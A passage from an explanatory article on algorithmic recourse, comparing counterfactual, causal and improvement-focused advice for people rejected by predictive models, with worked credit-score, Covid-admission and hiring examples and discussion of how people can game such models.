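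Under its own causal model, the causal search can't do worse than the ordinary method, because it can always choose the ordinary recommendation if that one works and nothing easier does. The size of the reduction in effort depends on that model, which Karimi and colleagues built by choosing a graph and fitting linear regressions to it. Nobody checked whether following the advice would have changed people's circumstances as the equations predicted.

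The effect of an action also depends on whether the existing causes keep operating. Suppose A's income rises by 2 and a relative gives A €1,500 to put into savings. If A keeps saving as before, savings become 16 + 3 + 1.5 = 20.5 and the score is 44.5, which passes. If the calculation instead fixes savings at 18 + 1.5 = 19.5, it cuts the link from income to savings, and the score is 43.5, which fails. The equations alone don't determine which calculation applies, because that depends on what A will do with the extra income.

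### A better score without a better outcome

If A borrows the €6,000 needed in savings from a relative, A's score rises to 44 and A passes. But A now has a debt that the score doesn't count, and is probably no more likely to repay the bank. Karimi and colleagues' method would accept this solution, because its target is the model's decision.

König and colleagues distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the actual outcome that the model predicts. In one of their examples, a hospital admits visitors without a test only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. The model uses symptoms, so a visitor could get in by taking cough drops. Cough drops change the prediction but not the infection, because symptoms are an effect of the infection. Vaccination could change both the prediction and whether the visitor is infected.

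Their method looks for the cheapest action that makes the good outcome sufficiently likely. If γ is the probability of that outcome after the action, and the model accepts people whose predicted probability is above t, then the probability of acceptance is at least

(γ − t)/(1 − t)

provided that the model's predictions after the action average γ. Rejected people have a prediction of at most t and accepted people at most 1. If a share η is accepted, the average is therefore at most η + (1 − η)t, and solving for η gives the bound. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% get accepted.

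König and colleagues compared the methods on simulated people, for whom they knew the true causal model. When the predictor used effects of the outcome as well as causes, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse led to almost no improvement in the outcome. In a hiring task, both recommended only changes to the applicant's profile on GitHub, a code-sharing site, such as adding more commits (recorded code changes). The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience. Its advice took more effort to follow, but other models with similar accuracy nearly always accepted people who followed it and often rejected people who followed the other methods. These results depend on correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available.

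Advice that raises only the score can also stop working once many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, return to the hiring example. Software can generate daily commits, so if many applicants use it, commits stop indicating skill. A company that retrains its model on the new data will give commits less weight, and applicants who followed the advice may be rejected again. A software engineering degree still indicates skill because people learn from studying for it. They prove that advice can undermine itself in this way if it recommends changing effects of the outcome, or if those effects influence which action it recommends. They therefore advise recommending changes only to causes.

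One could also change the model so that people no longer benefit from gaming it. König and colleagues decided against this in 2022 because features that are easy to manipulate can be very useful for prediction. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) designs the model and the recommendations together, and reports both less incentive to game the model and better predictions. The two positions may be compatible, since a feature that predicts well before people respond to the model may predict badly afterwards.

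### When the model's own answer is the right one

An auditor who wants to know how the bank's model treats income should use the query with savings held fixed, and so should a programmer looking for a bug. The causal answer can change even when the model hasn't. If people began to save €200 of each extra €1,000 instead of €500, the causal answer for A's pay rise would fall from 12.5 points to 11, while the query with savings held fixed would still give 10.

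People who want to contest a decision are in a similar position. König and colleagues describe someone who can't enter an event because a model predicts a high Covid risk, partly from their country of origin. Country of origin correlates with something that affects infection but doesn't itself cause it. Advice to get vaccinated might help the person get in next time, but it wouldn't reveal that the model used their country of origin. Learning that a different country of origin would have lowered their predicted risk wouldn't help them get in, but it would give them grounds for a complaint.

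*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* criticises common counterfactual algorithms because they can report spurious correlations instead of causes and effects. This is a serious fault in advice about how to act, but a spurious correlation that the model relies on may be just what an auditor is looking for. Karimi and colleagues also want to keep counterfactual explanations for checking fairness and robustness, though they would rather call them "contrastive" because the methods don't use a causal model of the world.
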